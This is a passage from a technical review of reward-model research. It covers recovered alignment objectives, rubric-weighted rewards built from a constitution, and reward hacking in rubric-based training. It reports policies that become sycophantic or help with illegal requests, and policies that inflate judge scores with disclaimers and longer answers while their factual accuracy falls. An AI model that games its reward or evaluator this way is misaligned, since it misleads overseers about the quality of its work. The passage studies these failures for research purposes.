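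The same caution applies to comparisons between reward models. Chen and colleagues trained policies on three public reward models using the same dialogue data, with three runs each. According to the recovered objectives, the policy trained on a 3-billion-parameter Skywork model learned to refuse unethical requests, whereas a 1-billion-parameter version encouraged vague answers on controversial topics (.37) and safety disclaimers (.29). The researchers conclude that the smaller model leads a policy to hedge instead of refusing. That could well be true, but three runs are few when the lists of objectives vary this much. Counting refusals and disclaimers would settle it. They also point out that the larger Skywork model has bigger weights than the DeBERTa model, including 1.20 for coherent explanations. These weights aren't comparable between reward models, because doubling all of a model's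 scores would double its weights.

The recovered objectives also change with the prompts. Using the same DeBERTa reward model, Chen and colleagues recovered concise summarising and emotional context on Reddit posts, step-by-step reasoning on maths and logic, and recommendations about flavours and ingredients on a dataset that includes cooking questions. This helps with choosing training data, but it means that a list of objectives describes a reward model only for a particular policy and set of prompts. The list may omit objectives that matter greatly on other prompts.

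### What people could recognise

Two of the studies with people concern whether the objectives explain the policy. In the first, 16 participants saw a response from the original trained policy and chose the most similar of four others. Three came from policies trained on the objectives that each method had recovered, and the fourth came from the untrained model. The researchers collected 480 judgements:

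| Source of the response | Chosen as most similar |
|---|---|
| Obj-Disco policy | 35.6% |
| Zero-Shot policy | 27.1% |
| Untrained model | 20.6% |
| Iter-Filter policy | 16.7% |

The Obj-Disco policy's lead over Zero-Shot is statistically significant, at least if all 480 judgements are treated as independent, which is a generous assumption when each person made about 30 of them. The study aimed to find out whether a policy trained on the recovered objectives behaves indistinguishably from the original, and these figures can't establish this. People chose some other response almost two-thirds of the time, and they chose the untrained model's in about one case in five. But even a perfect copy wouldn't be chosen every time, because the original policy itself writes different answers to the same prompt on different occasions. Including a second response from the original policy among the options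 would have shown how often a perfect copy would be chosen.

The second study tested the examples that Obj-Disco provides with each objective. A phrase like "enhance response completeness" is vague, so the method also selects a few trajectories to illustrate it, favouring those that come from different kinds of prompt and whose scores follow the objective's overall trend. Twenty participants saw four trajectories and tried to pick the matching objective from four options. They were right 39.9% of the time with Obj-Disco's examples and 25.5% of the time with random ones. Guessing would give 25%.

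The selected examples are clearly better than random ones, but 39.9% is low for an explanation that people are meant to rely on. Participants would score about the same if they recognised the objective a fifth of the time and guessed otherwise. The wrong options weren't especially close to the right one, since the researchers had instructed GPT-4o-mini to make them unrelated. Participants may have struggled partly because they had to read up to 20 responses per question, and partly because some objectives are hard to tell apart in practice.

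### How far the objectives are causal

Chen and colleagues present the first of these studies as evidence that Obj-Disco identifies the objectives that "causally drive policy behavior". Training a policy on the recovered list is an intervention, and it supports a causal claim about the list as a whole, namely that using it as a reward moves a policy some way towards the behaviour of the original policy.

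The claim that the original reward model responded to those qualities needs further evidence. Suppose the reward model counts only words, but Obj-Disco recovers "more detail" because detailed answers are long. A policy trained to give more detail will write longer answers, earn a high original reward and resemble the first policy, even though the explanation is wrong about what caused the score. Contrastive edits, such as padding an answer without adding detail, could reveal the mistake, but the regression can't because it only captures which qualities occur together in the policy's responses.

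The abstract of *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* on the ICML website refers to objectives that are causal to a model's behaviour "on some dataset". That restriction is sensible because the lists change so much with the prompts. But the evidence is still about complete lists rather than single objectives. Showing that the reward for permissiveness made the policy permissive would require training with and without that objective, keeping the others the same, and counting how often each policy helps with illegal requests.

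An experiment on repairing the reward comes closest to this. In the run that gave .52 to detailed descriptions of illegal activities, the researchers replaced that objective with one for reducing illegal or harmful advice and retrained the model on the new list. They then ran Obj-Disco ten times on the new policy and found no misaligned objective. If the detection rate were still 58.8%, all ten runs would miss only about once in 7,000 attempts, so the policy had almost certainly changed. However, the new list rewards avoiding harmful advice, which could make a policy safer whatever had caused the original problem. The new policy also learned from judged objectives rather than from the GPT-2 reward model. Deleting the harmful objective without replacing it would have distinguished these explanations, and the shoplifting example suggests that the policy might have kept complying.

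## Changing rubric weights and retraining: the constitution experiment

To test whether a weight predicts behaviour, researchers have to change only that weight, train a policy on the new reward and see how the policy behaves. The repair experiment with Obj-Disco swapped one objective for another, so it couldn't isolate the effect of a single weight. In September 2026, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues ran a more direct test in *From Constitutions to Control*. Starting from Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, they trained over 200 policies on different weightings of a reward that scores 89 behaviours separately.

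### From a constitution to 89 scores

The behaviours come from the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 to set out how its Claude models should behave. The document is 84 pages long (Larkin, 2026, *One effort to safeguard humanity*). Gaebler and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 divide it into sections and turn each section into rubric items. Each item has a quotation from the constitution, a definition of one behaviour, a scoring scale and notes for the grader. For example, "Firm under seemingly compelling arguments" concerns users who try to argue the model into crossing one of its absolute limits. A response scores 0 if the model holds firm or nobody makes such an argument, 1 if the model wavers slightly, and 2 if it treats the argument as potentially decisive.

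The researchers then revised the items over several rounds. They split an item on political balance into two, one for left-leaning and one for right-leaning arguments, because a single scale can't distinguish an answer that argues both sides from one that argues neither. They dropped the item on deliberate underperformance, which a grader can't detect from one response. They also had GPT-5.4-mini score the same responses repeatedly and used other AI agents to reword the items it scored inconsistently.

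This produced 329 items, about 60% of them on avoiding harm or being helpful. The number of items depends on how one divides the text. According to Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026), other researchers broke the same document into 205 rules. A finer division can also change the weights, because two items that measure nearly the same behaviour will split its weight, as helpfulness and correctness do in HelpSteer2.

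Many of the 329 items rarely came up in the experiments. The researchers kept every item they planned to steer, plus any item whose scores had an entropy of at least 0.47 bits in one of their four test settings. A yes-or-no item that applies to 10% of responses has that entropy. This left 89 items. ENCORE's formula would give large weights to many of the discarded items, because it weights the lowest-entropy rules most heavily.

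Dropping an item gives it a weight of zero. A behaviour that appears in 5% of responses has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the rule would exclude it however serious it was. A policy's behaviour could change on any of the 240 excluded items without directly affecting its reward.

### Fitting weights to a model's own rankings

For each prompt, the researchers assembled a pool of candidate responses that differed in the relevant way. Each poem or maths solution had five reviews, one for each rating from 1 to 5. Each political question had nine answers that argued the two sides to different degrees. Each harmful request had four responses: two from an existing dataset, a toned-down rewrite of the more harmful of those two, and a refusal. Each question about which of two jobs would suit somebody had two answers, one recommending each job.

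The model that the researchers were about to fine-tune scored every response on each item separately. Then, with the whole constitution in its prompt, it picked the best response in the pool, the best of those remaining, and so on until it had ranked them all. The reward is a weighted sum of the 89 scores, and the researchers fitted its weights to these rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options:

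P(y is picked next) = exp( r(x, y) ) / Σ exp( r(x, y′) )

The sum covers every candidate y′ not yet picked. If three candidates have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the one with reward 2 has a 67% chance of being picked first. If it is, the one with reward 1 has a 73% chance of being picked next.

The same model, Gemma, scored the responses, ranked them and was trained on them. If it can't distinguish a careful answer from a vague one, the error affects both the item scores and the rankings, and through them the choice of training examples. A good fit between scores and rankings won't reveal the error, because both contain it. The final evaluation is more independent, because a separate OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, judged the trained policies' political lean, helpfulness and harmfulness.

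### How a new weight reaches the policy

For each setting of the weights, the researchers picked the highest-scoring candidate for every prompt in a separate training set and fine-tuned the model to imitate those candidates. They mixed in a fixed set of ordinary instruction-following examples to preserve general ability. The prompts, candidates and training procedure stayed the same, so changing the weights could affect the policy only by changing which candidates were picked.

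To reward helpfulness more, Gaebler and colleagues added this term to the baseline reward:

β_help · σ · (total score on four helpfulness items)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the baseline reward among the candidates for harmful requests. The four items include "treating the user as an intelligent adult" and "engagement with the user's final goals". The weights on the harm items didn't change.

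An invented pool for one harmful request, with σ equal to 1, shows the effect:

| Candidate | Baseline reward | Helpfulness total | Reward at β_help = 0.25 | Reward at 0.5 | Reward at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 3.0 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Toned-down rewrite | 2.8 | 1 | **3.05** | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Safer original | 2.4 | 2 | 2.90 | **3.4** | 4.4 |
| Less safe original | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 3.0 | **4.5** |

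The refusal scores highest at the baseline, but each increase in the table gives the top score to a more helpful and less safe answer. If β_help rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the safer original would still score highest for this prompt. The top-scoring answer changes at different values for other prompts, so the average over 1,000 prompts changes more smoothly.

### Helpfulness brings harm with it

The harmful requests came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people rated pairs of responses for both helpfulness and safety. The researchers used only pairs in which the more helpful response was the less safe one. Raising β_help made all three models more helpful and more harmful. It had the same effect on types of request left out of training, such as psychological manipulation and insults.

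Harmfulness rose even though the weights on the harm items hadn't changed. The covariance formula predicts this when helpful answers also tend to be harmful, and the researchers had chosen prompts where that is the case.

A developer can still use the weight to choose a compromise between refusing too much and helping too readily. The researchers didn't vary the harm weights, so it is unclear whether raising them together with β_help would produce a better compromise or cancel the effect of raising β_help.

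### Political lean

For political lean, the researchers wrote a bank of 2,000 questions on 25 topics with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, wording some from the left, some from the right and some neutrally. They added this term to the reward:

(β_lean / 2) · σ · (right-leaning argument score − left-leaning argument score)

In this term, σ is the standard deviation of the baseline reward among the political candidates. The experiment used β_lean values of −3, −1, 0, 1, 3 and plus and minus infinity. An infinite value means keeping only the candidates with the most extreme difference between the two scores, then using the rest of the reward to choose among them. The judge then rated the trained policies' answers from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative).

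Raising β_lean made all three models more conservative. The trained models covered a political range comparable to that of the existing open and closed models the researchers tested, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of it. The change also appeared on seven topics kept out of training, including abortion, guns, climate and religion. This transfer is the most informative result, because the reward formula gives no reason to expect that selecting answers about immigration and taxation will change answers about abortion.

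Much of the rest of the result comes from the candidate answers. The researchers had instructed models to write strong conservative and progressive arguments, and fine-tuning on 1,000 answers of either kind would presumably shift most models. The rubric identified suitable answers and let the developer choose how much weight to give politics relative to everything else.

The researchers wrote the candidates this way because repeated samples from a model often vary little. The result is therefore hard to apply to on-policy training, where an attribute that barely varies rises slowly at first. The pools may also have removed correlations that would normally cause side effects. For instance, the instructions asked for political answers of about 120 to 160 words, so selecting more conservative ones could hardly make the policy wordier. In on-policy training, one-sided answers might also be longer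 or more confident, and the policy could find ways to exploit the rubric that no fixed pool contains.

### Varying both weights

The researchers trained each of these policies on both political answers and answers to harmful requests, using 33 combinations of the two weights for each model. Changing β_lean had little effect on harmfulness. Raising β_help mostly preserved the order of the policies from liberal to conservative, but it made some of them more liberal, especially the Gemma policies with a strong conservative weighting.

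Gaebler and colleagues consider some interaction unavoidable, because judgements about harm are partly political. The way answers are selected may also contribute, since the helpfulness term applies to political answers too. Suppose β_lean is 3, β_help is 1, both values of σ are 1, and all other scores are equal. A right-leaning answer gains 1.5 points if it leads a left-leaning answer by one point on the difference between the argument scores. But if it trails by two points on the helpfulness items, it loses 2, so the left-leaning answer is selected. The researchers released the selected answers, so anyone could check whether those answers became more liberal as β_help rose. If they didn't, the shift must have come from fine-tuning.

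Scores on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and IFEval, which tests instruction following, were broadly stable across the rubric weight settings. On IFEval, Qwen and GPT-OSS generally scored below the untrained models, while Gemma scored above, so the fine-tuning itself may have had more effect than the rubric weights. Each test used only 200 questions, so the margin of error is about six points for a score near 70%, and small losses could easily go unnoticed.

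Counting the sycophancy experiment, the researchers directly steered eight of the 89 items. Most other traits remain unmeasured. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy whenever someone corrects a reward, since their own length penalty made a policy overconfident. The constitution study, which Lamparth also worked on, doesn't report these three measurements for the policies with altered political and helpfulness weights. Scoring the trained policies' answers on all 89 items would be a good start, and would show whether scores on the 81 unsteered items changed.

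### A positive weight on sycophancy

Larkin quotes the constitution's statement that Claude "should avoid being sycophantic". It is hard to tell from a single response whether a model is being sycophantic, because praise for a poem may be deserved. The researchers therefore removed the user's opinion from the prompt, had the model answer again, and compared the two responses.

Suppose a user says they love a poem and the response rates it 5, while the reply to the neutral prompt rates it 3. The response has moved towards what the user wanted to hear, so it gets a sycophancy score of up to 4, depending on the size of the shift. If the user had said they disliked the poem, the same rating of 5 would be a move away from their opinion, which is covered by a separate item, "performative independence".

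The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. All three models had the full constitution in their prompts when they ranked the responses. Someone who had read the constitution would have predicted the wrong sign for Gemma, but the problem was visible in the list of weights before any training.

One possible reason is that a rule has less influence when it is part of a long document. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that AI judges are more lenient about a rule when it appears within a larger set. In one example, a response advised a user to try giving melatonin to a 10-year-old for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule on regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, which contains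 the same rule. The inconsistency grew with the number of rules. In the constitution experiment, the models scored items one at a time but ranked responses using the entire document, so when ranking they may have overlooked sycophancy that they caught when scoring items.

The positive weight could also come from a general preference for generous reviews. Suppose Gemma always prefers the highest rating, regardless of the user's opinion, and its neutral reply would give a poem 2. If the user likes the poem, reviews giving it 3, 4 or 5 count as sycophantic, and Gemma ranks them at the top. If the user dislikes it, only the review giving it 1 counts as sycophantic, and Gemma ranks it last. More sycophantic reviews are at the top than at the bottom, so the fitted weight could be positive even though the user's opinion never affected the ranking. Other rubric items, such as the one for excessively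 soft feedback, might account for this preference instead. Checking whether Gemma ranks reviews of the same poem differently when the user's opinion changes would distinguish the two explanations.

The three models also did their own scoring, so the difference in signs doesn't necessarily mean they value agreement differently. Fitting Gemma's rankings to Qwen's scores, and the reverse, would help separate differences in preference from differences in grading.

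To correct the incentive, Gaebler and colleagues subtracted a penalty:

β_sycophancy · σ · (sycophancy + performative independence)

Here σ comes from the baseline rewards of the candidate reviews. Penalising both items stops a response from improving its score by contradicting the user for show. The researchers trained on poems and maths solutions, then asked each policy to rate the same text from 1 to 5, once after the user said they liked it and once after they said they disliked it. The penalty substantially reduced the average gap between the two ratings in all three models. It also worked on written arguments, which weren't in the training data. With the stronger penalties, the gaps were smaller than those of the existing models the researchers tested, though they didn't disappear. The researchers attribute the remaining gaps partly to grading errors, since a sycophantic review that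 mistakenly gets a low sycophancy score can still win under any penalty.

GPT-OSS's baseline weight was already negative, yet the extra penalty still reduced its gap. A developer therefore can't predict from a weight's sign alone whether a policy will be sycophantic, because that also depends on the weight's size and on how the model behaved before training.

It is less clear whether the positive weight would have made Gemma's policy more sycophantic. The direct test would be to set only that weight to zero, retrain, and compare the policy with one trained on the original weights. The penalty instead changes two items at once. The researchers also refitted the rewards so that desirable behaviours couldn't have negative weights and undesirable ones couldn't have positive weights, but this re-estimated the other weights too. Penalties had qualitatively similar effects with the refitted rewards.

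The gap between ratings is an incomplete measure, because a policy that rated every text 3 would have a gap of zero. Checking whether correct maths solutions still received higher ratings than incorrect ones would detect this.

### Injected gender bias

A rubric can also keep a bias out of the reward by having no way to express it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, set out the theory using university admissions. If the bias in the human scores depends only on gender, a model that predicts those scores as well as its features allow will have

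bias = baseline bias + (men's advantage in the human scores) × (how clearly the features reveal gender)

The baseline bias is the bias the model would have if it learned from the unbiased scores. The last factor is the average change in the predicted probability that an applicant is male when someone changes names, pronouns and similar cues from female to male. It was 0.912 for standard text embeddings of 1,112 applications to a master's programme. If men's scores go up by an average of one point and women's go down by one, the injected bias adds 2 × 0.912 = 1.82 points on a scale from 4 to 20. The baseline was −0.67, so the model would favour men by 1.15 points. If the features revealed nothing about gender, the last factor would be zero and the injected bias would add nothing.

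Gaebler and colleagues tested the idea with job recommendations. Each prompt described a person and offered two jobs, one in an occupation where at least 90% of workers are women and one where at most 10% are. The researchers presented each description once with a woman's name and once with a man's. A policy that ignores the name recommends the same job both times, so half of its recommendations match the stereotype.

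To inject bias, the researchers used a probability q, which they varied from 0 to 1, of reversing each preference that went against the stereotype. Before any reversals, 52% to 58% of the preferences matched the stereotype, depending on the model, and at q = 1 all of them did. The researchers then trained five neural reward models on these preferences, refitted the rubric reward, and used each reward to select training examples for new policies.

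With neural rewards, increasing q substantially raised the share of stereotyped job recommendations. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which weren't in the training data. With rubric rewards, the share of stereotyped recommendations changed little for either jobs or films. These results are for GPT-OSS, and the reported results for Gemma and Qwen are similar. Restricting the signs of the weights made little difference, so the protection seems to come from the rubric itself.

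The rubric includes an item for discrimination, but it measures only how far a recommendation differs from the one the model gives when it doesn't know the person's gender. Suppose the model recommends nursing when it doesn't know the gender. Recommending electrical work then gets the same score whether the person is called Ashley or Michael, so no weight on this item can favour nursing for Ashley and electrical work for Michael. Other items can still introduce bias if the grader's scores depend on the name, for instance if it gives a stereotyped recommendation a higher score for care for the person's situation.

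The comparison with neural reward models was somewhat uneven. The neural models trained on 400 hiring preferences, all subject to the reversals, while the rubric reward used 200, along with unchanged rankings from the other three experiments. If we count each pick from a pool as one choice, the hiring preferences made up only about 6% of the choices that determined the rubric's weights, so the other choices may have diluted the bias. Fitting the rubric reward to the same 400 preferences alone would show how much of its protection against the bias comes from the rubric items.

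### Explaining a reward model and replacing it

At q = 1, every hiring preference matches the gender stereotype, so any accurate explanation of the preferences would have to mention gender. The rubric reward can hardly represent this pattern, which makes it safer to train on but a poor explanation of the preferences it was fitted to.

SAFER and *reward-lens* try to explain an opaque reward model by finding parts that account for the scores it already gives, including the undesirable ones. ArmoRM and SARM instead replace the opaque model with a new reward built from parts that people can read, and use that to train the policy. *QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) also builds a replacement, with separate evaluations for principles such as helpfulness and honesty instead of a single opaque score.

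The constitution study belongs with the replacements because the researchers fitted their weights to rankings by Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS, not to the scores of an existing reward model. As a check, they compared the rubric rewards with five neural reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. On harmful requests, the rubric rewards based on Gemma and Qwen agreed with the neural models about as well as the neural models agreed with one another. The one based on GPT-OSS agreed much less, with Spearman correlations of 0.35 to 0.45. In the versions with restricted signs, the correlations were 0.69 to 0.91 for Gemma and Qwen and 0.37 to 0.50 for GPT-OSS. Agreement was lower in the other three experiments. Some of the disagreement may be an artefact if the correlations pool responses to different prompts, since the average reward for a prompt is arbitrary.

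An explanation of Skywork with a correlation of 0.4 would miss most of what determines Skywork's rankings, so we can't use the weights on the 89 items to explain why a policy trained with Skywork behaves as it does. The low correlation may be harmless or even welcome if the aim is to replace Skywork. The researchers caution that closer agreement isn't necessarily better, because models trained on human preferences can reward sycophancy.

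A developer could use the same items to study that question. Skywork has already scored about 4,000 of the candidate responses, so the developer could fit the 89 weights to those scores. Training one policy on the responses Skywork selects and another on those the fitted sum selects would then show whether the two policies learn the same traits.

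## Decomposed rewards under stronger optimisation

In the constitution experiment, a policy could learn only from fixed pools of answers. On-policy training removes this limit, and as optimisation gets stronger, the policy can write answers unlike any the reward's designers examined. Gaebler and colleagues leave open how well their rubric would work in that setting, and warn that optimisation could exploit any behaviour missing from it. An explanation such as "this reward is mostly about correctness" may therefore fit ordinary answers well but fail for those produced under strong optimisation.

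### Leaving a valued quality out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses an agent whose reward strictly increases with some of the attributes people value and does not depend on the others. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and raising any attribute uses some of the agent's limited resources. If optimisation converges, every attribute left out of the reward ends at its lowest level.

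To prove this, suppose an ignored attribute ended above its minimum. The agent could then raise the reward by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase a rewarded one, so optimisation can't have finished.

Suppose a policy has 12 units of effort to divide among completeness, accuracy and relevance, and its reward counts only completeness. An answer's value to the reader is the sum of the square roots of the units spent on each quality, so each extra unit spent on a quality adds less value than the one before.

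| Stage of training | Completeness (the reward) | Accuracy | Relevance | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5.00 |
| No spare effort left | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.00 |
| Later | 10 | 1 | 1 | 5.16 |
| End | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.46 |

At the start, three units are unused, so completeness can rise without lowering accuracy or relevance, and the reader benefits. Once those units are used, every extra unit given to completeness is taken from accuracy or relevance. Someone who checked the policy at the second stage would have concluded that the reward was working.

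The covariance formula can predict the opposite, that an unrewarded attribute will rise, because this happens whenever higher-scoring answers tend to have more of it. Both predictions can be right at different stages of optimisation. While all attributes can still improve, the more complete answers may also be the more accurate ones. Completeness and accuracy start to compete only when they can no longer improve together. Correlations measured on ordinary answers reflect the earlier stage.

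It is less clear how far the theorem applies to language models. Answers have token limits and readers have limited patience, but a policy that learns more about a subject could become both more complete and more accurate. The KL penalty also normally stops training well short of the end point. The ignored qualities therefore seem more likely to decline partially than to fall to their minimum.

Strong optimisation can still produce a bad answer when the reward includes every attribute. Suppose the reward in the example were 1.1 × completeness + accuracy + relevance. Although the weights are nearly equal, an even split scores 12.4 points and putting everything into completeness scores 13.2. Hard optimisation therefore ends at the same bad answer as before. A weighted sum lets one attribute make up for any shortage of another, but readers don't accept that trade. Capping each score, as a scale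 from 0 to 4 does, helps because an attribute at its maximum can't add any more reward. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's framework to an agent whose objective includes all the attributes people care about, and finds conditions under which its optimum can still be catastrophic.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) starts from five axioms: quality has many dimensions, evaluation is finite, optimisation is effective, resources are limited, and dimensions interact combinatorially. It proves that an optimised agent will put too little effort into dimensions that its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method. Quality on those dimensions could still improve somewhat, so this is a weaker result than proving that it falls to the minimum.

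They also argue that evaluation coverage shrinks towards zero as agents get more tools, because the number of quality dimensions grows faster than the number of tools, while evaluation grows at most in proportion to it. With 5 tools there are 10 pairs that could interact badly, and with 50 there are 1,225. An evaluator who can run two checks per tool covers every pair with 5 tools but only about 8% of them with 50. This suggests that a developer who adds attributes one at a time could fall steadily further behind, although low coverage isn't necessarily alarming, since most of the pairs may be harmless.

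### Training preferences and attributes together

Attribute ratings might still make a reward harder to exploit, even if the list is incomplete. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) test this in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. Their model, SMORM, has one network f that turns a prompt and response into an embedding, and two linear heads that read it. The first head, w_S, gives a single preference score. The second, W_M, predicts a set of attribute ratings a, such as the five in HelpSteer2. The training loss adds the usual loss for each:

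loss = −E[ log σ( w_S · (f(x, y⁺) − f(x, y⁻)) ) ] + E[ ‖W_M f(x, y) − a‖² ]

The two averages can use different datasets, but both terms train the shared network. After training, a developer can score responses with the preference head alone (SMORM-F), the mean of the attribute scores (SMORM-L), or an average of the two (SMORM-M).

The researchers expect the attribute ratings to help with unfamiliar responses. A preference head trained alone can learn to rank its training pairs using shortcuts that may fail on answers from other sources. Predicting five ratings forces the network to keep information about correctness, coherence and other attributes in the embedding, where the preference head can use it. The preference pairs also help the attribute head, because they are far more plentiful than attribute ratings.

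They support this with a theorem that bounds the mean attribute score from below:

mean attribute score ≥ c × preference score − ε

If c is 0.5 and ε is 1, a response with a preference score of 6 has a mean attribute score of at least 2. The guarantee weakens as ε grows. The theorem assumes that embeddings are bounded, so any two linear heads satisfy an inequality of this form if ε is large enough. A bound on the mean also does little to constrain any one attribute, since the mean is still 2 when correctness scores 0 and the other four attributes score 2.5.

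For the policy experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on one collection of preferences (Skywork's) and took the policy's prompts from another (Unified-Feedback). They ran PPO on 20,000 prompts. On 1,000 held-out prompts they also ran best-of-n sampling with n up to 405, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 5. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, stood in for true quality. With Gemma 2B as both policy and base for the reward models, the gold scores moved as follows:

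| Reward model | PPO | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| GRM (also trained to generate text) | Rose | Fell |
| ODIN (separate scores for quality and length) | Fell | Rose modestly |
| Separate preference and attribute models, combined | Rose | Rose, but did worse than a plain preference model |
| SMORM-F and SMORM-M | Rose most | Rose most |

When prompts and preferences came from the same collection, the gold score of a policy trained on a plain preference model rose slowly and then declined, while the preference model's own score kept rising. With SMORM, the gold score kept increasing. With reward models built on Mistral 7B and unfamiliar prompts, however, the policy didn't clearly exploit either the plain model or GRM, although SMORM still did better.

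Joint training also improved accuracy. With 40,000 preference pairs plus HelpSteer2, the Gemma preference head rose from 64.2% to 71.0% on RewardBench, and the Mistral attribute head rose from 66.0% to 79.9%.

This is decent evidence that attribute ratings make a reward model more robust, but it doesn't show that the attributes explain the policy. SMORM-F doesn't use the attribute head when it scores a response, and its policies did about as well as SMORM-M's. Any benefit from the ratings therefore came through the embedding during the reward model's training. SMORM-F's reward has no attribute weights, so a developer couldn't trace a policy's trait to one. The benefit may not depend on those particular attributes, which could be tested by training the second head on helpfulness alone or on shuffled ratings.

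SMORM-M averages its scores for HelpSteer2's five attributes, including verbosity, so a wordier response gets a higher reward. NVIDIA, using the same ratings, gave verbosity a negative weight. A rising gold score wouldn't show whether SMORM-M's policies had become long-winded, particularly if the gold model also rewards length.

### When the judge is too generous

Rubric rewards provide more to inspect because a judge model grades each criterion separately. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues used a rubric reward to train Qwen2.5 7B on-policy with GRPO, on medical and science questions that each had their own rubric. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the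 panel on 92% of each.

Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just started to receive credit. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in wrongly credited criteria. Broadly, the judge gave credit for meeting part of a criterion, for points the answer only implied, and for addressing the right topic without making the required claim.

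The researchers could not have seen this in GPT-4o-mini's scores, because the policy had learned to inflate them. In every run, the training reward peaked at or near the final checkpoint. The separate criteria became useful only when a second, stronger judge scored them too, which let the researchers see on which criteria the two judges disagreed.

They also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They gave the current policy the rubric as instructions, had it answer, and measured how much less probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being given it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer can use it to judge roughly when to stop training, but not to identify which trait is going wrong.

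Other researchers report similar exploitation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge so that they can tell when a policy starts to exploit them. In ordinary training, several biases are mixed together, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has found. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) finds that the quality of answers to questions unlike those in training rises and then falls.

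*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random subset of criteria at each training step, whereas *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Dropout makes it harder to explain a policy by its rubric weights. If every criterion is equally likely to be left out, the relative weights averaged over many steps are roughly those of the full rubric, so they can't account for any difference dropout makes to what the policy learns.

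### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

A more accurate judge reduced the exploitation but didn't produce answers that independent judges liked better. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the final policy from the medical run that used GPT-OSS-120B. When the three frontier models had the rubric in front of them, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

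| | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This looks much like the invented example at the start of this section, with completeness rising at the expense of nearly everything else. A defender of decomposed rewards might reply that separate scores would at least have shown where the reward was accumulating. The rubric scores for the same training run make it possible to check. In the table below, the last column multiplies each change by the category's share of the weight:

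| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before | Met after | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a particular statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +6.2 |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +3.2 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +2.9 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +0.8 |
| Follows a style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +0.6 |
| Is factually correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +0.1 |
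| Avoids something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |

The reply is partly right. Disclaimers have 8.4% of the weight but account for more than a fifth of the 13.5-point total gain, and a developer who noticed that might well have guessed that the policy was adding boilerplate. The drop in the last row is another warning, and neither is visible in the total.

The table is misleading, however, on the qualities that matter most. After training, the policy met more of the correctness criteria, but its rating for factual correctness fell by 0.85. It also met more than twice as many disclaimer criteria, but its safety rating fell slightly. A developer with only the rubric scores would have reported that the policy had become more correct and more careful. The same mismatch appeared on HealthBench, where the score on correctness criteria rose from 0.685 to 0.732 and the rating for factual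 correctness fell from 4.78 to 4.36.

The probable reason is that answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and a correctness criterion can miss some of the claims a longer answer adds. The fall in the rating may also partly reflect length, because the judges' instructions tied the rating to the number of errors. One or two incorrect claims meant a 5, and five or more meant a 1. An answer with 20 claims and 2 errors would get a 5, and one with 60 claims and 6 errors would get a 1, though 10% of the claims are wrong in both. Mahmoud and colleagues found almost no relation between the overall rubric score and the rate of errors, so the policy may have been about as reliable per claim as before, though it still gave readers more false medical statements.

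The instructions also told the judges to score a long answer with several mistakes below a short accurate one, which favours the original model. No humans compared the answers, and each configuration had only one training run. The size of the decline is therefore uncertain, although all three judges agreed on its direction.

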